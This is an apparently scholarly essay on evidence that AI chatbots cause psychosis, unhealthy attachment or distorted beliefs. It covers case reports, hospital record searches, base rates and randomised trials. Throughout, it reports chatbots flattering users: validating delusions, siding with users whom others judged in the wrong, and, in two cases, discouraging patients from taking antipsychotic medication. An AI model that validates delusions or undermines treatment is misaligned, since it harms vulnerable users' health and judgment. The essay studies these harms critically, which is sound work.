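| Question | Yes | No | Ms A | Man in his thirties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do earlier reports establish this reaction? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Did symptoms begin after the exposure? | +2 | −1 | +2 | +2, or 0 if unknown |
| Did they improve when it stopped? | +1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
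| Did they return when it resumed? | +2 | −1 | +2 | 0 |
| Could other causes explain them alone? | −1 | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| Did they return on a placebo? | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Was there a toxic level in the blood? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Did severity follow the dose? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Had something similar caused this before? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Is there objective evidence? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 4 | 2 or 0 |

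Ms A's case is "possible" on both this scale and the WHO-UMC system. Her score of 4 is generous because it includes three points for her recovery without the chatbot and her relapse when she used it again, though other things changed both times. Before she recovered, her doctors stopped the chatbot and the stimulant together, let her sleep and gave her antipsychotics. When she relapsed, the chatbot, the stimulant and the sleep loss had all returned after the antipsychotic had stopped. Pierre and colleagues add that the second set of delusions arose largely without encouragement from ChatGPT, which had moved to a newer model that Ms A found "much harder to manipulate". Without those three points she scores 1, which is still "possible". A reviewer who accepted a psychiatrist's examination as objective evidence could instead raise the 4 to a 5, which would make the case "probable".

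The man's case is "possible" or "doubtful", depending on whether his mania began before the conversations. Shah and Morrin think the drugs are the more likely cause and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative.

A score of 4 is not unusually low for this kind of illness. *Acute Psychosis and Dissociative Syndrome Following Binge Recreational Nitrous Oxide Use* describes a woman who became psychotic after inhaling large amounts of laughing gas. Blood tests showed that the gas had disrupted her vitamin B12, but she also scored 4 because the drug MDMA and severe sleep loss could also have caused her psychosis. Some researchers count such cases. *Performance of a trigger tool for detecting adverse drug reactions*, a study of older hospital patients, counted every case rated "possible" or higher as a drug reaction. By that rule, Ms A's psychosis would count as a chatbot harm, but a register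 that required a rating of at least "probable" would exclude it.

The grade also depends on which event the reviewer assesses. In the emergency department, the man refused olanzapine, an antipsychotic, and said a chatbot's advice had influenced him. In his transcript, ChatGPT discourages him from taking it. The evidence that the chatbot contributed to this refusal is much stronger than the evidence that it contributed to his mania. He later gave the same prompt to another company's model or another version of ChatGPT, which suggested that he see a doctor, so a better reply was at least possible.

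In *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026) describe a 19-year-old who was already psychotic when his heavy chatbot use began, so the chatbot cannot have started his illness. But it agreed with him that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses of his antipsychotic tablets. He improved over three months after his doctors switched him to long-acting injections and he cut back on the chatbot. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas consider the skipped doses a likely reason the tablets had failed, but say his poor insight into his illness could have contributed.

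In one published case, a chatbot may have caused psychosis without flattering the user. A 60-year-old man replaced his table salt with sodium bromide, reportedly on a chatbot's suggestion, and became paranoid and began to hallucinate. Bromide poisoning is known to cause such symptoms, so the open question is what the chatbot told him. Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin (2026), in *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, include him in a review of what they call 35 clinical cases. These are 35 publications, including a survey of 1,004 students, an opinion article and a review of news stories, so 35 is not a count of patients.

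### Sleep, drugs and stopped medication

Sleep loss is the most common rival cause. Brás, Costa and colleagues (2022), in *ONLY IN DREAMS*, write that it can bring on hallucinations and delusions even in healthy people. Ms A had already lost a great deal of sleep before she opened ChatGPT, and that earlier loss is a possible cause separate from the chatbot. She then stayed up a second night talking to it. If the conversation kept her awake, the lost sleep is one of the ways the chatbot may have harmed her, and a reviewer who lists all her sleep loss under "other causes" will understate the chatbot's role. A timestamped log can help separate the sleep she lost before the conversation from the sleep she lost because of it.

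Stimulants are harder to assess. *Amphetamine-type stimulants in young adults with ADHD* reports that, among 221,846 people aged 13 to 25 who began treatment for ADHD, new psychosis was about 65 percent more common on amphetamine than on methylphenidate. Ms A took methylphenidate, the comparison drug, so the study doesn't show how much the drug raised her risk. Amandeep Jutla, a psychiatrist who did not treat her, thought the chatbot was unlikely to be the sole cause, according to Live Science's *A woman experienced delusions of communicating with her dead brother*. That seems right, though courts and drug-safety reviewers don't require a sole cause.

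Clinicians have also looked for physical illness. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at a London emergency department with a week of cold symptoms, total insomnia, confusion and grandiose beliefs. She heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. Over the previous three months she had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot, which suggested that she had supernatural powers. Doctors investigated extensively and found no underlying physical cause. But she probably had a viral illness, she had been drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks, and mood disorders ran in her family. About two months later she became depressed, and her doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder. The negative tests rule out some physical causes, but bipolar disorder is a strong alternative explanation, so the case is "possible" at best. She also recalled staying up for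 five hours at night to talk to the chatbot, so her insomnia raises the same difficulty as Ms A's.

The published case with the fewest alternative explanations comes from Denmark. In August 2026, psychiatrists described a man in his twenties who had no personal or family history of mental illness, took no drugs and drank little. He uploaded about 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT and asked for a psychological assessment. Over the following weeks he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement and could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market, and ChatGPT consistently encouraged him. His relatives thought he was sleeping less at the start, but his smartwatch recorded about eight hours a night. Seven months after leaving hospital he was well and working full time. He and his psychiatrists agree that the episode would not have happened without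 ChatGPT.

This case is stronger than Ms A's, and a reviewer might reasonably call it "probable", but it still has gaps. He was finishing a thesis while both parents and another close relative were seriously ill. Mania often first appears in early adulthood, and nobody will know for years whether he has bipolar disorder. He also kept using ChatGPT in hospital, and his symptoms began to ease anyway, so the case is not a clear test of whether stopping helps.

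A delusion about a chatbot can also mislead a reviewer into thinking that the chatbot caused it. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* points out that people with psychosis have worked current technology into their delusions for more than a century. A man who believes that his television is sending him messages would probably have been ill without a television. Pierre and colleagues argue that Ms A's chatbot was different because it answered her, and her log supports this with replies that encouraged the delusion as it formed. Such a log is good evidence that the chatbot took part, but much weaker evidence that she would have stayed well without it.

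### Searching hospital records

Hospital records should give a better idea than case reports of how common the problem is, because they cover everyone a service treats, not just patients someone found interesting enough to write about. Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center examined their records after seeing more patients with AI-related delusions, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026).

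Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the notes of 215,712 patients who received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026. They looked for words related to AI, kept only patients diagnosed with a psychotic disorder, and read the remaining notes, which left 73 people. Seventeen had used a chatbot for something neutral, such as finding recipes. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use. The remaining 28 had used a chatbot in a way that raters judged had made their psychosis worse, and the researchers call this group "AI psychosis".

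The raters classed the chatbot as an amplifier of existing symptoms in 18 of those 28 patients and as the object of the delusion in six. It seemed to have triggered new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases, and one patient fitted no category. The raters worked from clinicians' notes, not chat logs, and nobody has validated the rating system clinically. Still, the ratings give little support to the idea that chatbots commonly make healthy people psychotic.

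Seventeen of the 28, or 61 percent, were in their first psychotic episode, compared with three of the 17 neutral users. The chatbot triggered few of the episodes, but a first episode often builds up before anyone sees a doctor, so a chatbot can amplify symptoms that are already there. Most of the 28 also had other psychiatric histories, and 25 had taken psychiatric medication before. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people are especially vulnerable early in a psychotic illness. Doctors may also ask newly psychotic patients more about what has changed in their lives, and so record chatbot use more often than they do for patients whose diagnosis already seems to explain their symptoms.

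The 28 patients make up 0.013 percent of the 215,712 people who received mental health care there over more than three years, including people with mild anxiety and people who never used a chatbot. A psychosis diagnosis was required to be counted among the 28, but not among the 215,712. Bergson and colleagues describe the figure as conditional on that diagnosis, which could suggest a much smaller denominator. If, say, one patient in ten had such a diagnosis, the 28 would be 0.13 percent of those diagnosed.

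They also write that their figure "converges" with OpenAI's estimate that 0.07 percent of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but the two figures cannot be compared. OpenAI counted the share of people using ChatGPT in a given week whose messages looked worrying, whatever the cause. Vanderbilt counted people whose doctors diagnosed psychosis, recorded chatbot use, and described that use in a way that suggested harm. OpenAI's share is also more than five times as large, so the figures would not agree even if they measured the same thing.

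A Danish study shows why such matches can mislead. Researchers searched the records of 53,974 psychiatric patients in one region from September 2022 to June 2025 for "ChatGPT", "chatbot" and twenty misspellings suggested by ChatGPT. The words appeared in the notes of 126 patients. In 38 of them, two assessors judged that the notes were compatible with a harmful effect, most often delusions, suicidal thoughts or eating disorders, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. Those 38 are 0.07 percent of the patients, the same as OpenAI's figure, but OpenAI counted users over a week, while the Danish study counted psychiatric patients over nearly three years. The Danish count also includes problems other than psychosis, such as calorie counting, and only 11 of the 38 cases involved delusions.

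The assessors set a low threshold for causation, accepting a case if chatbot use "potentially" contributed to symptoms. The researchers warned that the notes are not evidence of a causal effect, because nobody knows how the patients would have fared without chatbots. They also found 32 patients who used chatbots in seemingly constructive ways, such as learning about their illness or feeling less lonely. An entry in an incident monitor, OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), nonetheless presents the study as evidence that harm occurred and states that chatbot use "directly led to" worsening illness. A count based on that entry would include suspected harms as established ones.

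Søren Dinesen Østergaard, one of the Danish researchers, believes the 38 cases are only a small part of the total, Aarhus University reports. The search may well have missed cases, since doctors did not routinely ask about chatbots and patients can use them without anyone recording it. The number of worrying entries also rose over time, but it would have risen anyway as more people used chatbots and more doctors read about the problem.

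### The 185 accounts and how far raters agree

The Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe chatbots have harmed them, collected a third kind of evidence: accounts submitted through a form on its website. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 of these accounts, 95 from users and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others. Clinicians found descriptions of delusions in 102. In 50 of those, the chatbot had validated the beliefs. More than half of all 185 accounts mentioned social isolation, and four described a death by suicide.

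People chose to fill in this form because they already thought a chatbot had done harm, so the accounts cannot show how common such harm is. The accounts also differ depending on who wrote them. Users and people writing about someone else differed by 54 percentage points in how often they described isolation, and by 38 points in how often they described loss of insight. Relatives may notice a delusion that the deluded person can't recognise, or they may write in only when things get very bad. They may also know less about the person's psychiatric history. Among users, 55 percent mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, compared with 9 percent of the second-hand accounts, but the form for second-hand accounts did not ask about one. An old illness can therefore easily look new in a second-hand account.

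Two clinicians rated each account separately, and on whether it described delusions they chose the same label 70.8 percent of the time. Some of that agreement would happen by luck. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The clinicians could choose among four labels, from "present" to "explicitly absent". Given how often they used each one, they would have agreed on about 39 percent of accounts by chance. Kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance they achieved. Here it is (0.708 − 0.39) / (1 − 0.39), or about 0.52. By convention, values from 0.41 to 0.60 count as "moderate".

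Drug-safety experts do only a little better. In *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods*, Mouton, Mehta and colleagues (2017) had four experienced raters grade 48 suspected reactions, with two raters assessing each case under each method. With the WHO-UMC categories, kappa was 0.61. Raw agreement was again 71 percent, but the raters regularly used more of the categories, so less of that agreement was due to chance. With the Liverpool tool, a flowchart adapted from the Naranjo scale, kappa fell to 0.27. One rater tended to choose "probable" and another "unlikely", whichever method they used.

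Suppose a register accepts only accounts that describe a delusion. The clinicians disagreed about roughly 54 of the 185 accounts, and a third rater settled those. Some of these disagreements would not affect the total, because they were only about whether delusions were absent or just unmentioned. But a different third rater could have changed the total of 102 noticeably, even with the same evidence and written threshold.

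Agreement was worse on whether the account described a new mental illness, with a kappa of 0.35. This makes causation harder to judge, because it matters a great deal whether an illness was triggered or worsened. Agreement was much better for events, with kappas of 0.74 for hospital admission, 0.78 for involuntary admission and 1.00 for death by suicide. A register would produce more consistent counts if it first recorded whether someone went into hospital or lost a job, and left the interpretation of beliefs to a clinician who can interview the person.

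### How many users would fall ill anyway?

Jongsma, Turner and colleagues (2019), in *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17*, combined studies of adults aged 18 to 64 and estimated a base rate of 26.6 first diagnoses of psychosis per 100,000 people a year. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 22.0 to 31.7. Morrin and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at 900 million. If chatbots had no effect at all, the expected number of first episodes among them in a year would be:

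900,000,000 × 26.6 / 100,000 ≈ 239,000

The confidence interval runs from 198,000 to 285,000. The true uncertainty is greater, because rates varied greatly between places, most of the studies were European, and ChatGPT's users include teenagers and retired people. Even if the estimate is off by a good deal, thousands of people a week will have a first episode of psychosis soon after using ChatGPT, and some of them will have spent the preceding nights telling it about their delusions.

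The fact that somebody used a chatbot and then became psychotic is almost no evidence that one caused the other. Even a thousand such reports would not show an excess over the baseline of 239,000 cases. To be evidence of causation, the reported cases would have to differ from ordinary psychosis in some way or come disproportionately from people with a particular kind of exposure.

The same arithmetic means that a real effect could go unnoticed. If one user in a hundred talked to ChatGPT for hours every night, and doing so doubled the risk of psychosis, those nine million people would have about 4,800 first episodes a year instead of 2,400. The extra 2,400 would be a serious harm but would raise the total among all users by only 1 percent, far less than the uncertainty in the base rate. A developer therefore can't cite stable national rates of psychosis as proof that its product is safe.

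### Bradford Hill's considerations

According to the Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Clinical assessment*, when several reports describe the same problem, the centre's reviewers turn to nine considerations that the English statistician Austin Bradford Hill set out in 1965 for judging whether an association is causal. They are the association's strength, consistency, specificity, timing, relation to dose, plausibility, coherence with other knowledge, support from experiments, and analogy with known causes. Hill did not intend them as a checklist with a passing score.

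Chatbots' sycophancy makes a causal link plausible, and the shared delusions of *folie à deux* offer an analogy that supports it. Reports from the United States, Canada, Britain and Denmark are also fairly consistent. However, doctors in all four countries have read the same news stories, which makes them more likely to notice and publish similar cases.

The cases differ on whether heavy chatbot use came before the delusions. The Danish student's did, but the 19-year-old's began afterwards. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, consider it equally plausible that vulnerable people are drawn into intensive use, which then makes them worse. The evidence for a distinctive illness is weak. They note that reports mention delusions far more often than hallucinations, which might suggest one, but grandiose delusions without hallucinations are also common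 in mania, and the 13-year-old did hear voices.

There is very little evidence on the most informative considerations, strength of association and dose. None of the case reports or record searches compares rates of psychosis between similar people who did and did not use chatbots, so they can't provide the relative risk needed to apply a court's doubling rule. Morrin and colleagues found intensive use in 23 percent of accounts, but this isn't evidence of a dose effect unless we know how common equally intensive use is among unharmed users. Experiments with simulated users can test a model's responses, but not whether those responses cause psychosis in people. The closest thing to an experiment in patients is stopping their chatbot use, but doctors have nearly always started other treatment at the same time.

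*The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, concludes that this evidence can suggest mechanisms but cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. That conclusion is fair about general causation but a little too strict about some individual patients. There is good reason to think that the 19-year-old's chatbot made his illness worse by encouraging him to skip his medication.

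### A study that could settle it

Better case reports would help, and Østergaard puts them first among three lines of research in Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. Psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), where Ms A was treated, are turning to patients' chat logs, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. Timestamped logs could show whether the first strange idea came from the user or the chatbot, and whether the user had stopped sleeping by then. Researchers could also compare each patient's chatbot use in the week before falling ill with the same patient's use in earlier months. This would remove the influence of genes and upbringing, which don't change from month to month, but it would not rule out that the illness had already begun and was driving the use.

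A large study that followed users over time could estimate the relative risk, but it would face the same problem. Randomly assigning users to chatbots would avoid this, because people on the edge of mania would be about equally common in each group. No ethics committee would let researchers give people a flattering model to see whether they become psychotic. But developers often release a new version to some users before others, and a developer that expected its new version to be safer could choose at random who received it first. With consent, researchers could link those accounts to health records and compare first episodes of psychosis in the two groups.

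At the ordinary base rate, the trial would need about 80,000 people in each group for a year to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of risk. Detecting a 50 percent increase would take nearly 290,000 in each group. A hospital could not recruit that many people, but they would be a small share of the users of a company that has 900 million, and countries such as Denmark already keep the necessary health records. If the effect is concentrated among heavy users, recruiting only them would make it easier to detect.

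A clear difference between the groups would establish that the older version can cause psychosis, or at least bring it on sooner. It would also give courts the relative risk they now lack. A null result would be harder to interpret, because both versions might be equally harmful.

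## When do attachment and changed beliefs count as relational or epistemic harm?

Relational and epistemic harms rarely leave a medical record, whereas a psychotic episode usually does, even if its cause is unknown. Walter, who gave up his Thursday lunches for a companion app, has never seen a doctor about it, and neither has a woman who now thinks her sister is a narcissist because a chatbot said so. Counting such cases requires a severity threshold that doesn't depend on a diagnosis.

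### What could replace a diagnosis?

Loss of functioning is the easiest threshold to check, because an employer or a landlord can confirm that someone has stopped working or paying rent. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, uses a scale of dependence based on functioning. On this scale, habitual checking is mild, difficulty functioning without the chatbot is moderate, and inability to function without it is severe. This threshold would miss Walter, who still does everything he used to do except have lunch.

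Loss of other relationships fits relational harm more closely. But people lose touch with friends for many reasons, such as a new baby or a move, and some relationships are worth losing. A woman who leaves a violent husband after talking to a chatbot has lost a relationship but is better off. Anyone counting these losses has to ask whether the person would want the relationship back.

A third possibility, taken from the study of addiction, is to count attachment as harm when the person is unable to stop. A man who has deleted the app four times because it keeps him from his children, and reinstalled it each night, has a much better claim to be counted than someone who is only sad at losing a chatbot. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) found that users of the companion app Replika were more pained by losing their companion than by losing other favourite products, but people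 also grieve for dogs, and we don't treat that grief as evidence that the dog harmed them.

The threshold for epistemic harm could be that a person has stopped responding to evidence, as when someone who used to check surprising claims now dismisses every source that disagrees with the chatbot. Merely holding a belief that no evidence would shift can't be enough, since plenty of people hold political or religious beliefs that way.

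### A trial with 981 ChatGPT users

Researchers have measured milder versions of some of these problems in randomised trials. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study from MIT and OpenAI, reports a four-week trial in which 981 adults were asked to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three ways of talking (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) with three kinds of topic (anything the person liked, a daily personal question, or a daily impersonal one such as how historical events shaped modern technology).

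Participants filled in questionnaires on loneliness (scored from 1 to 4), socialising with people (0 to 5), emotional dependence on the chatbot (1 to 5) and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with bad consequences. The table gives the main differences in final scores, adjusted for each person's earlier score. Lower is better in every row except socialising.

| Outcome | Neutral voice rather than text | Engaging voice rather than text | Personal rather than open topics | More time per day |
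|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Socialising | None reported | +0.03, not significant | None reported | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence | −0.07 | −0.11 | −0.06 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.04 |
| Did researchers assign it at random? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The randomised effects are small. A difference of 0.04 in loneliness scores is about a twentieth of the standard deviation between people, which was 0.77. Fang and colleagues also adjusted for the time people spent talking, which can distort the apparent effect of the voice because the voice changed how long people talked. People talked to the engaging voice for about six minutes a day and typed for a little over four.

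The last column is the most worrying, but participants chose how long to talk, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have talked for longer. Dohnány and colleagues add that the bad outcomes among heavy users came mainly from a subset of the most isolated participants, which would fit either explanation. Even the heaviest use was under 28 minutes a day, and the average was 5.3 minutes, while Daniel talked to his chatbot for most of his waking hours.

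Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did socialising. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether ChatGPT or the season caused either change. It can compare different kinds of chatbot use, but it can't show whether using a chatbot makes people more or less lonely.

### Trials of companions and warmer chatbots

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared participants who talked to a companion chatbot for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks with others who played word games. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the effect on their relationships. The chatbot users reported a stronger desire to connect with others after one week and after two. That could be a benefit, if talking to the chatbot made them want more company, or it could mean that the chatbot left them wanting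 something it couldn't provide.

The largest of these trials comes from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". The warmest version joked, claimed feelings and showed interest in the user, while the coldest was formal and distant. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday over four weeks. Another 1,506 people talked to the model only once.

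The warm versions increased attachment. Participants' sadness when conversations ended was six points higher on a 100-point scale than with the cold versions, and their intention to seek AI companionship in future was also about six points higher. Yet emotional health was the same in both groups (95 percent confidence interval of ±0.05 standard deviations), and social health showed no clear difference. Attachment can evidently grow for a month without measurably harming the average person, so attachment alone is a poor threshold for harm.

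Topic mattered slightly more. People who discussed emotional matters ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than people who discussed politics. Compared with people who had talked to the model only once, the emotional group was no worse off and the political group was better off. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that the emotional group missed a benefit rather than suffered direct harm. This is reasonable but uncertain, because they did not randomly assign people to a month of conversations or a single one.

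Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who grew sadder at the end of conversations while liking the chatbot less. This pattern resembles addiction, in which people go on wanting something they no longer enjoy, and 23 percent of participants showed it. The study reports a "number needed to harm" of 23, meaning that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more would show the pattern. The figures imply a rise from roughly 21 percent to 25 percent. A register that counted everyone with this pattern would include about a fifth of the people who talked to the cold version. The difference between the groups is useful evidence about design, but the pattern is much too common and too mild to count as harm in each person who has it.

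Repeated use seems to affect how people see a chatbot more than its memory does. In *Tailored to you*, Google DeepMind researchers Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people seek relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some chatbots remembered earlier sessions, others had a summary of a personal questionnaire, and the rest had neither. Changes in how close, competent and useful the chatbot seemed came mainly from repeated exposure, whichever version people used, though personalisation did affect how they sought advice and shared information.

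*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a challenging one, a neutral one and no chatbot in a three-week trial with 1,400 American adults. People in the chatbot groups discussed a personal problem of their choice in twelve sessions. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot came to find dealing with other people more effortful and less satisfying. This is an early step towards relational harm, because people who enjoy their friends less may see them less, but three weeks is too short to find out whether they do.

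*Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being through reduced human interaction, which is what Walter's daughter fears. This is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison, because bereavement alone could lead a man to use an app, stay at home and become unhappy.

### Flattery after a quarrel

Sycophancy can also damage a relationship by discouraging an apology. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Each person was randomly assigned a chatbot that either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them. People who got the endorsing chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than those who got the disapproving one. Their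 willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship was half a point lower, or about 10 percent.

Cheng and colleagues matched the endorsing chatbot's rate of endorsement to that of leading commercial models. They also tested eleven such models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In all 2,000 posts, the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51 percent of the time on average.

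We can't tell from the experiment how much of the gap comes from flattery. It had no neutral chatbot, so some of the gap may come from criticism making people more contrite. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because readers often took neutral replies as approval. They also measured intentions after one conversation, and a person who doesn't feel like apologising then may still do so a few days later.

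The "dependence" in the title refers to participants being 13 percent more willing to return to the sycophantic chatbot with similar questions, which is much weaker than being unable to stop. People also return to services that help them, so this isn't evidence of harmful dependence, though it helps explain why a company might leave the flattery in.

### False beliefs, overconfidence and weakened judgment

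Epistemic harm covers at least three problems that need different tests. Suppose a chatbot tells an office worker that her employer can't dismiss her while she is ill. If that is untrue where she lives, she has a false belief, which a lawyer can quickly identify. If she is 99 percent sure of it on evidence that would justify only 60 percent, she is overconfident, even if the claim is true. If she has stopped reading her contract because she always asks the chatbot, her ability to judge for herself may be weakening.

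A false belief may disappear with one correction. Overconfidence is worse because it makes Priya less likely to look for that correction. Weakened judgment may be the most serious of the three because it leaves her open to many later mistakes. To detect it, researchers would have to test her without the chatbot, or give her bad suggestions and see whether she notices. Akbulut and colleagues tried something similar by offering participants impossible uses for a household object. Losing a skill isn't always a harm. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who has GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars.

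Cheng and colleagues' other experiments give the clearest evidence on overconfidence. They asked 1,605 people to imagine themselves in one of four disputes, adapted from Reddit posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each person read either an endorsing or a critical reply, without knowing the community's verdict. In the first of these experiments, people who read the endorsing reply rated themselves more in the right than those who read the critical one, by 2.04 points, or about 62 percent. That implies average ratings of about 5.3 and 3.3 on the seven-point scale, so the average reader of the endorsing reply thought they were probably right, while the average reader of the critical reply thought they were probably wrong.

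Both groups had the same facts about the dispute, so the facts can't explain the difference. A Reddit verdict is an imperfect measure of who was right, but it gives some reason to think the endorsed readers were the overconfident ones. The live conversations had no such verdict. The researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts with fairly low stakes, as Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in a preprint with the same title, so some of those participants may have been entirely right to feel vindicated.

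When researchers told participants that a reply came from an AI rather than a human, participants trusted the source less, but the reply's influence on their judgments did not differ significantly. A "written by AI" label is therefore unlikely to prevent this kind of harm.

### Potential and actual distortion in Claude conversations

Experiments show what effects flattery can have, but not how often they occur in ordinary use. Sharma and colleagues tried to find out by having AI models classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for three kinds of distortion: beliefs about reality that become inaccurate, moral judgments that don't reflect the user's own values, and actions that go against those values.

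A transcript rarely shows a person's values or what they do next, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for harm. A conversation has severe potential for reality distortion if, for example, Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot, whether or not the user believes it more firmly afterwards. The researchers recorded distortion as actual only if the conversation contained signs of it, such as a user who filed documents because of a conspiracy theory, or one who sent a message Claude had written and came back to say "it wasn't me".

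| Finding | Share of conversations | Roughly one in |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential for reality distortion | 0.076% | 1,300 |
| Actual reality distortion | 0.048% | 2,100 |
| Actual distortion of actions | 0.018% | 5,600 |
| Actual distortion of value judgments | None detected | |

Conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried the most risk. About 8 percent of them had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software. Claude more often validated something the user already believed, and seldom invented the falsehood itself. These beliefs were most commonly about what another person was thinking or feeling, so the woman who has diagnosed her sister with narcissism is a more typical case than Daniel and his motor.

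Users who regret a message may never return to say so, which is why Sharma and colleagues think the figures for actual distortion are probably too low. But classifier errors can also push the figures up. A classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000 would produce a rate of 0.05 percent, which is as high as the reported rate of actual reality distortion. The researchers report that over 95 percent of the classifier's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels. A classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would meet that standard for all but the severe cases. The researchers acknowledge that the study doesn't provide precise estimates.

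The rates are per conversation, so they don't show how many people were affected; one user in a month-long spiral may account for dozens. In a separate sample of conversations that users had chosen to rate, the share with at least moderate potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether the model had changed or people had become more willing to discuss their troubles with it.

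### How beliefs can escalate in a conversation

Neither the trials nor the Claude study follows a belief as it develops over thousands of messages. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, did this with chat logs from 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots, 390,447 messages in all. A language model labelled each message according to whether it endorsed a delusion. Mehta and colleagues then fitted a statistical model in which every such message makes later ones more likely, with an influence that fades as the conversation goes on:

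influence after t turns = β × e^(−λt)

Here β is the influence's initial strength and λ is how fast it fades. The influence adds to the log-odds that a message endorses a delusion, and each added unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The model has four such influences because the user and the chatbot can each affect their own messages and the other's.

| Influence | Initial strength (β) | Half-life in turns | Average over the logs |
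|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A user's delusional message has a very strong effect on the chatbot, but the effect fades almost at once. The chatbot's effect on the user is weaker but lasts somewhat longer. At full strength, it multiplies the odds of another delusional message from the user by about 3.5, and two turns later by only about 1.25. The largest average influence is the chatbot's effect on itself, which Mehta and colleagues compare to a flywheel. Once the chatbot has called the motor historic, that remark stays in the text from which it generates later replies, and the chatbot tends to remain consistent with what it has written.

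When Mehta and colleagues removed the chatbot's influence on the user from their model, it fitted the logs far worse. That supports the feedback loop that Dohnány and colleagues proposed, but it doesn't prove that chatbots change beliefs. When two people discuss magnets, a mention by one predicts a mention by the other simply because they are on the same subject. The labels describe what users typed, which may differ from what they believed the next day, and human raters agreed only moderately on the labels. All 19 users had donated their logs to a study of chatbot harms. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of statistical dependence doesn't establish causation, and that the experiment that could do so would be unethical.

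Simulations avoid the ethical problem by leaving out the human. Dohnány and colleagues ran 300 short conversations between two copies of GPT-4o-mini, one of which played a user with some degree of paranoia. Each copy's paranoia increased the other's. We can learn from this how the model responds to a paranoid user, but very little about how a real person with paranoia would respond to it.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates conversations between a sycophantic chatbot and an ideal user, who revises her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. Even this user can become highly confident in something false. An example with invented numbers shows how. Suppose Daniel initially thinks his motor has a 10 percent chance of working, and assumes that the chatbot is twice as likely to praise a design that works as one that doesn't. Each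 round of praise doubles his odds, from 1 to 9 at the start to 32 to 9, or 78 percent, after five rounds. After ten, he is 99 percent sure. If the chatbot praises every design, its praise gave him no evidence about the motor, even though he reasoned correctly from his assumption.

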